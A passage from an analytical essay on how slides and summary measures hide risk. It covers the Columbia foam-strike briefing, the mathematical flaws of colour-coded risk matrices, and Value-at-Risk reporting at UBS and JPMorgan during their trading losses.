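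The team took the cancellation as a refusal of its own request. A contractor's manager had told the team's other leader that only a "mandatory need" would justify pictures. When the Board later asked team members what that meant, most of them shrugged. They had to show that the damage was dangerous before they could get the pictures they needed to show it. The engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, as engineers had on the eve of the Challenger launch.

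Rocha drafted an e-mail calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible" but did not send it, because he did not want to go over his managers' heads. On January 23 the team discussed including a slide in its briefing about the need for pictures, but eventually dropped the idea.

### The slide, line by line

At 7 a.m. on January 24, the team briefed Don McCormack, who managed the engineering support room for the mission. So many engineers came that some had to stand in the hallway. Tufte, who had criticized the Challenger charts, later analyzed the sixth slide of the Boeing presentation, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board printed his criticisms.

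The slide was titled "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration." "Conservatism" meant that the Crater model had overpredicted penetration in tests with small pieces, but a busy reader would probably conclude that the tiles were in better shape than feared. Tufte suggested the title "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models" instead.

The first line lists the tests the engineers had reviewed, using the unexplained abbreviation "SOFI" for sprayed-on foam insulation. In the Board's copy, one set of tests appears to come from Columbia's own flight, STS-107, but the released deck has an earlier flight, STS-87, which is almost certainly right. The next line reads that Crater "overpredicted penetration of tile coating significantly," but omits that this was true only of small pieces.

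Two lines then explain, in garbled grammar, that whether debris breaks the coating depends on its size and its speed at right angles to the tile. The only example is 200 feet per second for 3 cubic inches. Anyone who compared that speed with the foam's 125 feet per second would have thought the coating was safe, because the extrapolated figure of 33 feet per second was on the next slide.

The fifth line emphasizes how much energy soft foam needs to get through a hard coating, which is reassuring, but the sixth partly contradicts it: "Test results do show that it is possible at sufficient mass and velocity." The reader must infer that "it" means breaking into the tile. The next two lines say that foam can do "significant" damage once it is through, and that small differences in energy can have large effects.

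The statement that the flight was "significantly outside of test database" appears only after this. The decisive fact is a sub-point of a sub-point on the last line of the slide: "Volume of ramp is 1920cu in vs 3 cu in for test." The engineers left the reader to calculate the ratio. Tufte counted five uses of "significant" or "significantly," with meanings ranging from a detectable error in a calibration test to damage that would kill everyone aboard.

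Most of these criticisms are fair, but the rest of the deck was more alarming than this one slide. The title of the slide before it included the words "Significant Tile Damage." The slide after it compared the strike with one on STS-50, an earlier flight that had returned with a gouge half an inch deep. The engineers estimated that the Columbia foam had hit with about ten times as much energy at right angles to the surface. The deck still ended with "safe return indicated even with significant tile damage," provided that an unfinished analysis of several missing tiles turned out well. This conclusion, which the engineers believed, probably reassured people more than the size of any bullet point did.

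### From forty minutes to three

McCormack's briefing had taken about 40 minutes. An hour after it began, he summarized it for the Mission Management Team in about three, without the slides. According to the transcript, he told the managers that the analysis was not finished, that there could be significant tile damage, and that there was "a lot of uncertainty" about the size of the debris, where it had hit and at what angle. The Board later wrote that the uncertainties "dropped out" at this point, which is harsher on McCormack than the transcript warrants.

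He did not tell the managers that nobody had tested Crater on anything close to this size. He described it as the engineers' "official evaluation tool." Managers hear about uncertain inputs all the time, but a warning that the model itself might not apply would have undermined his answer.

Ham then shortened the answer further. She asked whether no burn-through meant no catastrophic damage, and McCormack agreed. When he added that the shuttle might lose an entire tile, she asked what he meant, and then whether it would be "a turnaround issue only," meaning repairs between flights. He agreed again. McCormack mentioned the leading edge in one muddled sentence, where he said he saw no issue if the foam had hit it.

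Ham also asked whether they had seen pieces of this size before. They had, but nobody mentioned the comparison with STS-50, which showed why that offered little reassurance. Calvin Schomburg, a tile specialist whom the managers trusted, repeated his view that there was no danger, though some people on the phone line could not hear him. The official minutes left out the debris strike.

Two days later Rocha complained in an e-mail that the briefing had left Ham thinking the work was finished, but he also reported that the last case, like the others, showed no safety problem. On January 27 a group of engineers, including Rocha, told a manager that they agreed with that conclusion, but most of the structural engineers still wanted pictures.

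### What the investigators said about slides

NASA officials repeatedly gave the Board presentation slides when it expected technical reports. The Board called this practice "endemic" and considered it an illustration of NASA's problems with technical communication. It also found it easy to see how a senior manager could read the Boeing slide without realizing that lives were at stake.

The Return to Flight Task Group, which checked NASA's work before shuttles flew again, judged in its August 2005 final report that NASA had fully met the intent of 12 of the Board's 15 recommendations for resuming flights. Seven members (Crippen, Daniel and colleagues, 2005) objected in the *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report* that scoring the recommendations one at a time made NASA's effort look better than it was. Tufte writes in *PowerPoint Does Rocket Science and Better Techniques for Technical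 Reports* that the Task Group agreed with the Board that slides were the wrong tool for engineering reports and that written technical reports were better.

Tufte (2003), in *Columbia Accident Investigation Board*, goes further and blames the software. He argues that PowerPoint is inherently defective, because otherwise nearly all of its users would have to be stupid and nearly all users of other methods not. He overlooks the possibility that people use slides for hurried work and would write equally bad memos in the same time. Tufte mentions that Boeing's engineers had only two or three days. In the discussion under Tufte (2005), in *PowerPoint Does Rocket Science*, a reader named Will Judge objected that text documents are just as prone to muddled thinking and that many also bury their conclusions. Another reader, David Glover, rewrote the Boeing slide in three bullets: the tests used small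 pieces, the real piece was much larger, and "We don't know how much damage this could cause."

Glover's version seems to show that a slide could have carried the warning. Testing whether slides make such warnings less likely requires experiments that compare slides with memos. A later NASA case suggests that bad slides need not lead to a bad decision. Tufte strongly criticized a 33-slide foam deck from the review before a July 2006 launch, but thought the decision to launch was reasonable.

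### Did a slide cause the loss?

The popular version of the story appeared early. Design Observer complained in 2003 that Tufte again wanted to blame bad information design for the loss of a shuttle, as he had after Challenger. *The Columbia Evidence*, a reprinted 2004 magazine article, calls one slide "pivotal" in the executives' failure.

The slide cannot have led anyone to turn down the pictures, because NASA withdrew its request for them on January 22 and the Boeing deck is dated January 23. The Mission Management Team did not see the slide on January 24, though Tufte notes that the slides also circulated by e-mail.

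Before the flight, managers had already come to treat foam strikes as a maintenance matter because foam had hit shuttles many times and they had all come home. This was another case of Vaughan's normalization of deviance. Two flights earlier, foam from the same part of the tank had dented a box on one of the boosters. NASA classed it as an accepted risk and kept flying. On January 21 Ham called the reasoning behind that decision "lousy." But she was also due to help manage the next launch, which NASA would have had to delay if the reasoning proved unsound.

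Ham also received a clear warning in ordinary prose. On January 22 she asked by e-mail whether foam was too light to endanger the shuttle. Lambert Austin, a senior NASA manager, replied "NO," explained that foam damage could be catastrophic, and named the leading-edge panels among the critical areas. He was writing about foam in general and did not tell her that this strike was dangerous. The e-mail still had none of the slide's faults, but it did not lead her to ask again for pictures.

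Nobody on the Mission Management Team asked how large the test pieces had been, what foam would do to a leading-edge panel, or how good the military's pictures might be. Any of these questions could have exposed the gaps in the analysis. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board suggested an even simpler request: "Prove to me that Columbia has not been harmed."

The engineers' conclusion was also wrong. In the four ways a finding can fail, somebody in the organization knows better, but here the people closest to the evidence believed that Columbia could land. Even a faithful summary would have given Ham the wrong answer, along with good reasons to doubt it. The slide's main fault was that it hid those reasons. The Board thought that the slide's headings and layout reinforced what management already believed, and that McCormack thought the Boeing analysis was more rigorous than it was. If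 he had seen Glover's three bullets, he might have told Ham about the test pieces, and she might have reconsidered whether to get pictures.

By then it was probably too late for a rescue. After the accident, NASA worked out what it could have done if it had discovered the damage early. Astronauts would have inspected the wing on a spacewalk on January 20, and crews would have worked around the clock from January 21 to have the shuttle Atlantis ready by February 10. Columbia's crew would have rationed their supplies to last until February 15. The Board called this plan "challenging but feasible," provided that managers knew about the damage before January 22.

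If the January 24 briefing had led to pictures that day and a spacewalk the next, the same schedule would have had Atlantis ready on about February 15. The crew would have begun saving supplies five days later than in NASA's plan, so the supplies would have run out sooner. The remaining option was for astronauts to patch the hole with scrap metal and a bag of water that would freeze in place, a repair NASA rated "high risk." Page had asked for pictures a week before the briefing, when there was still time to try either the rescue or the repair.

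## Mathematical analysis of risk matrices and color-coded ratings

NASA's engineers could have chosen clearer charts and wording, but some reporting formats lose information no matter how carefully people fill them in. The most common of these is probably the risk matrix, a grid that rates a risk by combining a likelihood band with a severity band. *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (2025) describes matrices as the most widely used risk management tools and notes that standards recommend them.

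To build a matrix, a company chooses the number of rows and columns, divides likelihood and loss into bands, and colors each cell. Green usually means acceptable, yellow means monitor and reduce if possible, and red means unacceptable. Staff then estimate how likely each hazard is and how much it would cost, find the matching cell and report its color. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel write in *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices* that most oil and gas companies require staff to act on everything in red, so the color may determine whether they act.

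Boards like matrices because they are easy to explain and fit dozens of risks on one page. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* recommends them partly so that senior managers are not "swamped with masses of information on less significant matters." This is the same as Simon's argument about attention, and it is a good one if the colors rank the risks correctly.

### Two risks on either side of a line

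Suppose a company's risk matrix divides likelihood into bands of 20 percentage points and losses of up to $10 million into bands of $2 million. Risk A has a 39% chance of costing $3.9 million, and Risk B has a 21% chance of costing $4.1 million. Multiplying likelihood by loss gives the expected loss, which is the average cost if the company faced the same risk many times. It is $1.52 million for A and $0.86 million for B, so A's is 77% higher.

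A and B both have likelihoods in the 20–40% band, but B's loss is $0.2 million larger, which puts it just inside the next loss band, $4–6 million. If ratings never improve as losses grow, B must be rated the same as A or worse, even though A is 18 percentage points more likely.

Moving the line would only create the same problem for another pair of risks. Expected losses range from $0.4 million to $1.6 million in A's cell and from $0.8 million to $2.4 million in B's, so the ranges overlap. A curve through all risks with the same expected loss slopes downward, because a larger loss must be less likely to have the same expected value. Cell edges are horizontal or vertical, so these curves always cut across them. Near any edge, some risks on the supposedly safer side therefore have higher expected losses than some on the other side.

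### Cox's three conditions

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), Cox accepted that no matrix could rank every risk correctly and looked for conditions that a reasonable matrix should still meet. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains these conditions and gives several of the proofs.

Weak consistency means that every risk in a red cell has a higher expected loss than every risk in a green cell. Red and green cells therefore cannot share an edge, since an equal-risk curve would cross it. The bottom row and left column cannot contain red cells, because both extend to zero and include risks with almost no expected loss. A matrix that uses red and green must have a third color to separate them.

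Betweenness requires that a small increase in likelihood and loss not move a risk directly from green to red. Red and green cells therefore cannot touch, even at a corner.

Consistent coloring requires risks with roughly the same expected loss to have the same color. No grid can achieve this everywhere, so Cox required it only for red and green. A cell must be red if it contains risks as high as those in other red cells and none as low as those in any green cell. It must be green if it contains risks as low as those in other green cells and none as high as those in any red cell. Yellow is for cells whose risks overlap with those in both red and green cells, or that lie between red and green cells.

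If the bands are equally wide and start at zero, these conditions leave a designer almost no choice. The left column and bottom row must be green, and the next column and row cannot contain red. A three-color matrix has only one valid coloring at 3×3, with a single red cell, and only one at 4×4, with four. There are two at 5×5. This is the one that Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, reproduces, with the invented company's dollar bands added:

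| Likelihood | $0–2m | $2–4m | $4–6m | $6–8m | $8–10m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100% | Green | Green | Yellow | Red | Red |
| 60–80% | Green | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Red |
| 40–60% | Green | Green | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| 20–40% | Green | Green | Green | Green | Green |
| 0–20% | Green | Green | Green | Green | Green |

The matrix is consistent, but it is not very useful because 17 of its 25 cells are green. Risks A and B are both green, but so is a 39% chance of losing $9.9 million, which few directors would call acceptable.

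Two risks placed at random on this grid will have the same color about 52% of the time, so the board cannot tell from the colors which is greater. About 16% of the time, one will be red and the other green, the only case in which the colors guarantee the right order. In the remaining 32%, one is yellow, and the order is usually right but not guaranteed. Cox estimates that typical matrices correctly and unambiguously compare even fewer random pairs, less than 10%.

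The conditions also assume that the board cares only about expected loss. A company that could survive ten losses of $1 million but not one of $10 million should color its matrix differently. *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* (Wall, 2011) argues that the colors are meaningless unless the decision-maker has chosen them. Wall simulated 20 years of earthquake costs and applied a formula for how strongly a manager dislikes losses. Given the same forecast, a manager who counted any cost above 20 units as a loss would find the risk significant, but one who counted only costs above 28 would not.

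### When the worst hazards are also the rarest

A matrix can do worse than chance when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, meaning more severe hazards are less likely. Cox showed this with a 2×2 matrix. Suppose a company rates a risk "low" if its likelihood is under 50% and its loss under $5 million, "high" if it exceeds both limits, and "medium" otherwise. Suppose also that likelihood starts at 75% and falls by 10 points for each extra $1 million of loss.

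A 70% chance of losing $0.5 million then rates as medium, as does a 5% chance of losing $7 million. Each has an expected loss of $0.35 million. But a 37.5% chance of losing $3.75 million rates as low, although its expected loss is $1.41 million. Every medium risk on this line has a smaller expected loss than every low one. A manager who always dealt with the medium risks before the low ones would be wrong every time, which is worse than choosing by coin toss.

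The frequency and severity of real hazards are often negatively correlated, because organizations work hardest to prevent the worst outcomes. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) tested Cox's warning on 12 infections that can spread through blood transfusions, using Canadian data. The correlation was −0.81, but the matrix still put the higher risks in the higher color. An error appeared only when the researchers added hypothetical infections based on the trend in the data. A negative correlation therefore makes it possible, but not certain, that a matrix will rate a smaller risk above a larger one.

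Even in this test, the infections rated low differed in risk by up to a factor of 1,000. The "true" risks also depended heavily on judgment. The researchers set severity on a scale from 10 to 100,000, and by their figures Epstein–Barr virus, with a frequency of 90% among donors, posed 900 times the risk of HIV. A reader who finds that absurd is disagreeing with the severity scale, which color ratings would have hidden.

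### How the numbering changes the ranking

Many companies number their bands and multiply the two numbers to get a risk score. Thomas and colleagues took an example from the drilling industry with six bands on each axis. They scored it once with 6 as the worst band and once with 1 as the worst:

| Outcome | Likelihood | Loss | Score and rank if 6 is worst | Score and rank if 1 is worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
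| Severe loss of drilling fluid | 40% | $1–5m | 5 × 4 = 20 (first) | 2 × 3 = 6 (second) |
| Well-control problem | 10% | $5–20m | 3 × 5 = 15 (second) | 4 × 2 = 8 (third) |
| Blowout | 5% | Over $20m | 2 × 6 = 12 (third) | 5 × 1 = 5 (first) |

Reversing the scoring scale moves the blowout from last place to first, although nothing about the well has changed. The reversal replaces each score with 7 minus that score, and multiplying the new scores can put the products in a different order. Of the 30 industry papers that Thomas and colleagues reviewed, five used descending scales and 25 used ascending ones.

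In another test, they assumed losses of $3 million, $12.5 million and $50 million for the three outcomes. The expected losses are then $1.2 million, $1.25 million and $2.5 million, so the more common numbering ranks the outcomes in exactly the wrong order. The blowout figure is partly a guess because the top band has no upper limit. A $20 million accident would be in the same column as a $50 billion one on the scale of BP's Macondo blowout.

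The ranking is also sensitive to where the band limits are set. Thomas and colleagues redrew the likelihood bands so that each upper limit was a fixed multiple of the one below it. The well-control problem ranked first when the multiple was 2.15 and last when it was 2.20, a difference too small for any company to defend in setting its limits.

Companies must also decide how to combine the likelihood and severity scores. *Optimizing Ethical Risk Reduction for Medical Intelligent Systems with Constraint Programming* (2025) describes several formulas, including a simple average and one that gives more weight to severity. Wall reproduces a US Army matrix and describes its scores as weighted products, but the numbers in the cells are weighted sums. A catastrophe that almost never happens scores higher than a likely event with marginal consequences if the scores are added, but lower if they are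 multiplied.

Krisper objects to all such arithmetic because the scores are ordinal. They rank the bands, but a 4 need not be twice as bad as a 2, just as a runner who finishes fourth need not have taken twice as long as the one who finished second.

### Why ratings cannot be added up

A lower-rated risk can cause a greater total loss than a higher-rated one, so a board that sees 30 green entries and one red one could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the red one is the main problem. Krisper repeats an example from Cox in which one machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another leaks ten pounds once a week. An American military standard would rate the small leaks as medium and the large one as high, because it rates the severity of each leak separately, even though the small leaks add up to 52.5 pounds a week.

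Companies can also turn a red risk green by splitting it into smaller entries. Suppose any of ten independent faults could cause the same $9 million failure, and each has an 11% chance of occurring. In the 5×5 matrix above, each fault would be green. But the chance that at least one occurs is about 69%, so a single entry for the failure would be red. This can happen unintentionally, since listing each fault separately may look more thorough.

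The international standard for risk assessment techniques, as quoted by Vatanpour and colleagues, lists as one limitation of risk matrices that no fixed number of low risks is equivalent to a medium risk. A board therefore can't add up the ratings as it could add up expected losses in dollars.

Even the total expected loss would not show whether risks have a common cause. Suppose five risks each have a 10% chance of costing $1.8 million. If they are independent, the chance that all five happen, costing $9 million, is 1 in 100,000. If they all happen together when a shared supplier fails, that chance is 10%. The colors and the total expected loss are the same in both cases. The drilling example has a similar problem, because Thomas and colleagues treated its outcomes as independent but noted that a blowout implies a loss of well control.

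A single cell also hides the range of possible outcomes. If a computer failure usually costs $1 million but costs $50 million one time in ten, an assessor could enter the usual loss, the worst loss or the average of $5.9 million. Each choice is defensible, but they may lead to different colors. The cell hides uncertainty about likelihood too. An assessor would have to put the hypothetical AI company's test result in a single band, even though its interval extended above and below 20%.

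### The case for matrices, and for better ones

Practitioners often defend matrices even though they know about many of these flaws. According to Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix*, when Bratvold presented the drilling paper in 2013, some of them replied that matrices were good communication tools. Bratvold answered that people who use matrices are "having the wrong conversation."

Talbot (2018) defends matrices, writing that they keep risk workshops on track and prompt discussions that are sometimes more useful than the rating. This is plausible, but Thomas and colleagues knew of no published study showing that matrices improve decisions. They conceded that anything that gets people talking about risk may be better than nothing.

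Talbot also complains that critics test badly designed matrices on vaguely worded risks, and cites the drilling example. This is partly fair, because numerical definitions would remove a good deal of confusion. "Frequent" meant more than once a year in one of the 30 papers and more than once in ten years in another. But Risks A and B have exact figures and exact bands, and the matrix still ranks them in the wrong order. Neighboring cells can cover overlapping ranges of risk even when the definitions are clear enough for two assessors to choose the same cell.

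Vatanpour and colleagues take a more moderate position, which seems right. They would keep using matrices to start a discussion and sort a varied list of hazards, but would not make the decision by color alone. The Ministry of Defence guidance likewise describes a matrix as a quick way to find the risks that deserve more attention.

A company that wants to keep its matrix can improve it by using logarithmic bands, an idea Vatanpour and colleagues credit to Levine. For example, each band could be ten times as large as the one below. The band numbers then measure orders of magnitude, and adding them gives a rough measure of expected loss, so Krisper's objection to arithmetic mostly no longer applies. The ranges of expected loss in two cells still overlap if their totals differ by 1, but not if they differ by 2 or more. One diagonal strip of yellow is therefore enough for weak consistency, and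 two are enough for betweenness, provided that the lowest bands contain no red if they run down to zero. Risks A and B would fall in the same cell, which is less misleading than ranking them in the wrong order.

In most risk matrices the severity bands don't overlap, so a weather forecaster might give a 9% chance each to moderate, severe and extreme rainfall. If warnings start at 10%, this forecast triggers none, even though the chance of at least moderate rainfall is 27%. An 11% chance of moderate rainfall and no chance of anything worse would trigger a warning. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) fixes this by defining the bands as "moderate or worse," "severe or worse" and "extreme." The forecaster gives a likelihood for each, and the highest resulting warning applies.

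Taggart and Wilke also derive the likelihood limits from the costs of being wrong. If a false alarm costs *f* and a missed event costs *m*, it is worth warning people once the probability reaches

*f* / (*f* + *m*)

For a flood that would close a school, Taggart and Wilke suppose that a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, which puts the limit at 25%. A board could set its own limits this way, but it would first have to discuss how bad each kind of mistake would be. Because every band has a number, Taggart and Wilke can also score the forecasts against what happened.

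*Comparing Traditional and Graphical Risk Matrices* (Kutej, Rass and Alexandrowicz, 2025) compared an ordinary matrix with one on which users could mark a range to show uncertainty. Healthcare professionals assessed the same scenarios with both. The two methods gave systematically different results, especially for probabilities, but this difference alone does not show which method is more accurate.

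Official guidance leaves most of these choices to the company. Thomas and colleagues report that the 2009 international standard rated matrices "strongly applicable" to identifying and analyzing risks but did not prescribe the bands or colors. Primatech notes that process safety, which covers plants such as refineries, has no industry or government standard for matrices. Perhaps unsurprisingly, all 30 of the drilling industry papers broke at least one of Cox's rules.

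New risk matrices can still give very different ratings to similar risks. *A European high-capacity 100 MeV-per-nucleon heavy-ion facility for electronics irradiation* (2026), a design study for a facility at the physics laboratory CERN, uses a 3×3 matrix in which "low" and "high" cells touch at two corners. If its bands were equal thirds, a 32% chance of losing 66% of the maximum would rate as low, while a 34% chance of losing 67% would rate as high, even though the expected loss would be only about 8% greater. The study also grades the impact on performance, schedule and cost separately but reports only the worst of the three, so a risk that would damage all three can get the same rating as one that would only cause a delay.

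The designers had a sensible reason to depart from Cox's coloring. It would have rated an unlikely but severe failure as low, so they rated it medium. A company that makes the same choice can limit the damage by printing the estimated likelihood and loss beside each color. A director who saw "39%, $3.9 million" next to "21%, $4.1 million" could tell which risk was larger without knowing how the matrix works.

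## Value-at-Risk and what bank boards were shown

Since the 1990s, most large banks have reported trading risk to directors as a dollar figure called Value-at-Risk, or VaR. It is the loss that a portfolio has a stated probability of not exceeding over a set period. A dollar figure avoids many of the faults of a color-coded risk matrix, because directors can set a limit on it and compare it with last month's figure or with the bank's profits. But it also reduces thousands of positions to one number. UBS and JPMorgan Chase each lost billions on positions that looked small in their VaR figures, and inquiries into both losses examined what senior people had been told.

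### The 4:15 report

Around 1990 Dennis Weatherstone, who ran J.P. Morgan, wanted a page every afternoon showing how much the whole bank might lose by the next day. Finextra's *The risk revolution that we all forgot* gives the request as "give me a daily report on our risk exposure." Staff delivered the page at 4:15, after the markets closed. They needed a common unit for currencies, bonds and shares, and used VaR.

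The bank published its method in 1994. It also developed Fourfifteen, a program that ran in Microsoft Excel. Some 40 institutions used it, according to FX Markets. In 1996 the Basel Committee, which sets standards for bank supervisors worldwide, let banks use their own VaR models to work out how much capital to hold against trading losses. Banks could now give the same kind of number to directors, regulators and shareholders.

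For a loss L and a confidence level α, such as 95%, the definition is:

VaR_α(L) = the smallest x for which P(L > x) ≤ 1 − α

One common way to estimate value-at-risk (VaR) is to calculate what today's positions would have gained or lost on each of the last 500 trading days, then sort the results. The 95% VaR is the 26th-largest loss, because at most 5% of the days, or 25, may have a loss greater than the VaR.

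A bank with a one-day 95% VaR of $10 million should expect to lose more than that about one trading day in 20, or roughly 12 times a year. VaR doesn't measure how much more. Even specialists use wording that obscures this. Risk.net's *JP Morgan logs two VAR breaches as trading revenue slumps* describes VaR as an estimate of "the largest potential daily trading loss." The same article reports that the bank's losses on two days in late 2024 were 108% and 262% of its VaR.

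### Two bonds

Suppose a bond has a 4% chance of defaulting. If it defaults, the bank loses 100; otherwise, it loses nothing. The chance of any loss is below 5%, so the bond's 95% VaR is 0. It would still be 0 if a default cost the bank 100 million.

Suppose the bank holds two such bonds whose defaults are independent. The chance that neither defaults is 0.96 × 0.96, or 92.16%, which leaves a 7.84% chance of losing at least 100. That is above 5%, while the chance of losing 200 is 0.16%, so the VaR of the pair is 100.

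If two trading desks hold one bond each, both can truthfully report a VaR of zero. A director who adds the desks' figures will get zero for a bank whose VaR is 100. A VaR limit could also encourage a trader to take more risk. Splitting 100 equally between the two bonds, instead of putting it all into one, cuts the chance of losing all of it from 4% to 0.16% but raises the VaR from 0 to 50.

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a sensible measure should have. The one that VaR lacks is subadditivity, which requires the risk of a combined portfolio to be no greater than the sum of the risks of its parts:

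ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y)

VaR has the other three properties. Doubling every position doubles it, adding cash reduces it by the amount added, and a portfolio that always loses at least as much as another never has a lower VaR.

Expected shortfall has all four. It is the average loss in the worst cases, here the worst 5%. For one bond, those cases consist of the 4% in which it defaults and another 1% in which nothing happens, so the average is (4 × 100 + 1 × 0) ÷ 5, or 80. For the pair, they consist of the 0.16% in which both default and 4.84% in which one does:

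(0.16 × 200 + 4.84 × 100) ÷ 5 = 103.2

| | One bond | Sum of two separate reports | Both bonds together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% VaR | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 95% expected shortfall | 80 | 160 | 103.2 |

Expected shortfall shows that each bond is dangerous and that holding both is less risky than the separate reports suggest. *Raising Value at Risk* (Wirch, 1999) discusses a closely related average as a way to avoid VaR's problem.

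VaR is subadditive at the usual confidence levels if gains and losses follow a bell curve. It can fail to be subadditive when a bank owns assets that nearly always pay a little and very occasionally lose a lot. UBS owned many such assets in 2007.

### UBS and the positions that counted as zero

UBS, Switzerland's largest bank, wrote down about $42.8 billion in 2007 and the first half of 2008, largely on securities tied to American mortgages. In April 2008 it published a report to shareholders on the causes. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission, the bank's regulator, then carried out its own investigation. Its report, *Subprime Crisis* (2008), confirmed the bank's conclusions "in all relevant aspects."

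About half of the write-downs came from the "Super Senior" layer of collateralized debt obligations, or CDOs, which banks made by bundling mortgage securities and dividing the bundles into layers. The lower layers took the first losses, so the Super Senior layer at the top had the highest credit rating, AAA, and paid very little interest. UBS owned $50 billion of it. Some was left over from CDOs the bank had built itself, but it had bought $20.8 billion from others, according to the shareholder report quoted in Salmon's *How UBS Lost Money on Super-Senior Bonds*.

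UBS protected the largest group of these holdings with contracts that covered only the first 2% to 4% of any loss in value. Past price movements suggested that this was plenty, so staff treated the holdings as fully hedged and counted their risk as zero. On a $1 billion holding, 2% protection would cover the first $20 million of losses. If the holding fell in value by 10%, UBS would lose the remaining $80 million, even though it had reported no risk on the position.

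Staff considered the positions "VaR neutral" and so left them out of key internal risk reports. Senior managers received only net figures and had no concise overview of the bank's total subprime holdings. In August 2007 UBS had 173.8 billion Swiss francs of positions exposed to a fall in the US mortgage market and 66.1 billion francs of offsetting positions. Someone who saw only the difference between two such figures could not tell how much depended on the hedges working.

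UBS's leaders repeatedly refused requests for higher limits, and the Swiss Federal Banking Commission described the board's appetite for risk as conservative. But the Super Senior holdings used almost none of those limits. Most business lines had no cap on the face value of their holdings. Such a cap requires no model, and a director could have understood it at once.

Stress tests, which estimate losses in an imagined crisis, were the executive board's main tool for managing risk and should have covered what VaR left out. However, staff had rejected harsher assumptions as unrealistic, and the tests relied on AAA ratings just as the VaR model did. Directors who saw two reassuring results might reasonably have thought that one confirmed the other.

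One warning did reach a senior committee. After losses at Dillon Read Capital Management, a UBS investment business that also owned mortgage securities, internal auditors told the group's risk subcommittee that AAA-rated CDOs could deteriorate suddenly once losses had wiped out the layers beneath them. The subcommittee asked for a detailed study of whether the investment bank had similar risks, but the results arrived after the crisis had begun.

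The investigators found no sign that risk staff had seen the danger and kept quiet. As with Columbia, the people closest to the evidence mostly believed that things were fine. A list of holdings by face value might have helped executives more than a fuller summary of staff views, because it would have let them question that belief. The inquiry is limited evidence because UBS investigated itself first and did not try to weigh the causes against one another. The regulator also blamed the bank's growth strategy and the cheap internal funding it gave its traders, neither of which was a reporting problem.

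### JPMorgan and the London Whale

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase, the bank that had popularized VaR, lost more than $6 billion in its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits. The losses came from credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. Bruno Iksil built up positions in London so large that other traders called him the "London Whale." A task force of JPMorgan managers and a committee of its directors both investigated. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published its own account, *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, in March 2013.

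The VaR reports worked at first. In January 2012 the office exceeded its VaR limit for four days in a row and pushed the whole bank over its limit of $125 million. According to the Senate investigators, e-mails about the breaches went to the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and other top executives. Dimon approved a temporary increase in the bank's limit to $140 million. JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) shows that managers raised the limit because they expected a new VaR model.

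The office began using that model on January 30, and its reported VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million, although the traders had not halved their risk. Over the first three months of the year, they roughly tripled the portfolio, to $157 billion by the Senate investigators' measure.

An error caused some of the drop. The model ran on a series of Excel spreadsheets, and staff copied data from one to another by hand. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) reports the task force's finding that a mistaken formula had lowered the VaR. The formula was meant to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. If a rate rose from 2% to 3%, the result should have been 1 ÷ 2.5, or 40%, but the spreadsheet gave 1 ÷ 5, or 20%. The mistake halved the apparent volatility of that input, but it may not explain the whole fall in VaR, because the new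 model also used a different method.

The larger problem was that the office over its limit had developed the model that brought it back under. The task force found that the person who built the model had never built a VaR model before. CFO magazine's account of the findings adds that some of the office's risk managers did not feel independent enough to challenge it, and that its chief risk officer was new and still learning the job. There may have been good technical reasons to replace the old model. But an executive who hears that a unit has broken its limit, and that a better model will soon fix this, ought to ask whether the unit will hold smaller positions afterward.

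Other measures still showed warning signs. The Senate investigators counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits and warning levels from January to April. In late February one measure put the possible loss over a year at $6.3 billion, and a senior risk officer in the office dismissed the early results as "garbage." That measure covered the worst 0.1% of outcomes over a year, while VaR covered the worst 5% over a day, so the figures were bound to differ. But scaling the $66 million VaR to the same period and probability, assuming a bell curve, gives only about $2 billion, and the gap should have been explained before anyone dismissed the larger figure.

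JPMorgan also gave the public the lower number. On April 13 it reported an average first-quarter VaR of $67 million for the office. On May 10, after returning to the old model, it revised the figure to $129 million. The Congressional Research Service's *JP Morgan Trading Losses* records concerns that the switch to the new model had left investors without adequate disclosure of the risks.

Directors seem to have heard less than Dimon did. The task force criticized the office for not taking its concerns to senior management and the board, and said that Dimon "could have better tested" what he was told. According to JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013), the directors' committee recommended clearer presentations to the board's risk committee, with more systematic reporting on model approval, major limits and how managers responded to breaches. Some of these practices were already in place, but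 the recommendations suggest that directors had not reliably been getting the facts they most needed in January: the office was over its limit, it was changing its model, and the change would halve the VaR figure.

JPMorgan kept changing models. Better Markets' *JPMorgan Switches Risk Model Again After Whale Loss* quotes a Bloomberg report that a switch later in 2012 cut the bank's estimated risk by 24%, to $115 million, which implies about $151 million under the old model. GlobalCapital's *JPMorgan Uses New VaR Model For Derivatives* counted four new models for credit derivatives since the start of the previous year. A quarterly VaR chart over such a period partly reflects changes in method. A bank could address this with little effort by printing the old and new models' results side by side for a few months after each switch.

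### Would expected shortfall have helped?

The two-bond example shows a fault in VaR itself, which no amount of care in preparing the report can remove. Most of what went wrong at UBS and JPMorgan was of another kind:

| Fault | Where it lies | Would expected shortfall fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| VaR stays the same however large the losses beyond it are | The number | Yes, if the model includes those losses |
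| Desks' figures can add up to less than the bank's risk | The number | Yes |
| UBS counted partly hedged positions as zero | Its use | No, they would still count as zero |
| JPMorgan's spreadsheet understated volatility | Its use | No, the error would lower both measures |
| A unit over its limit supplied a new model | Its use | No |

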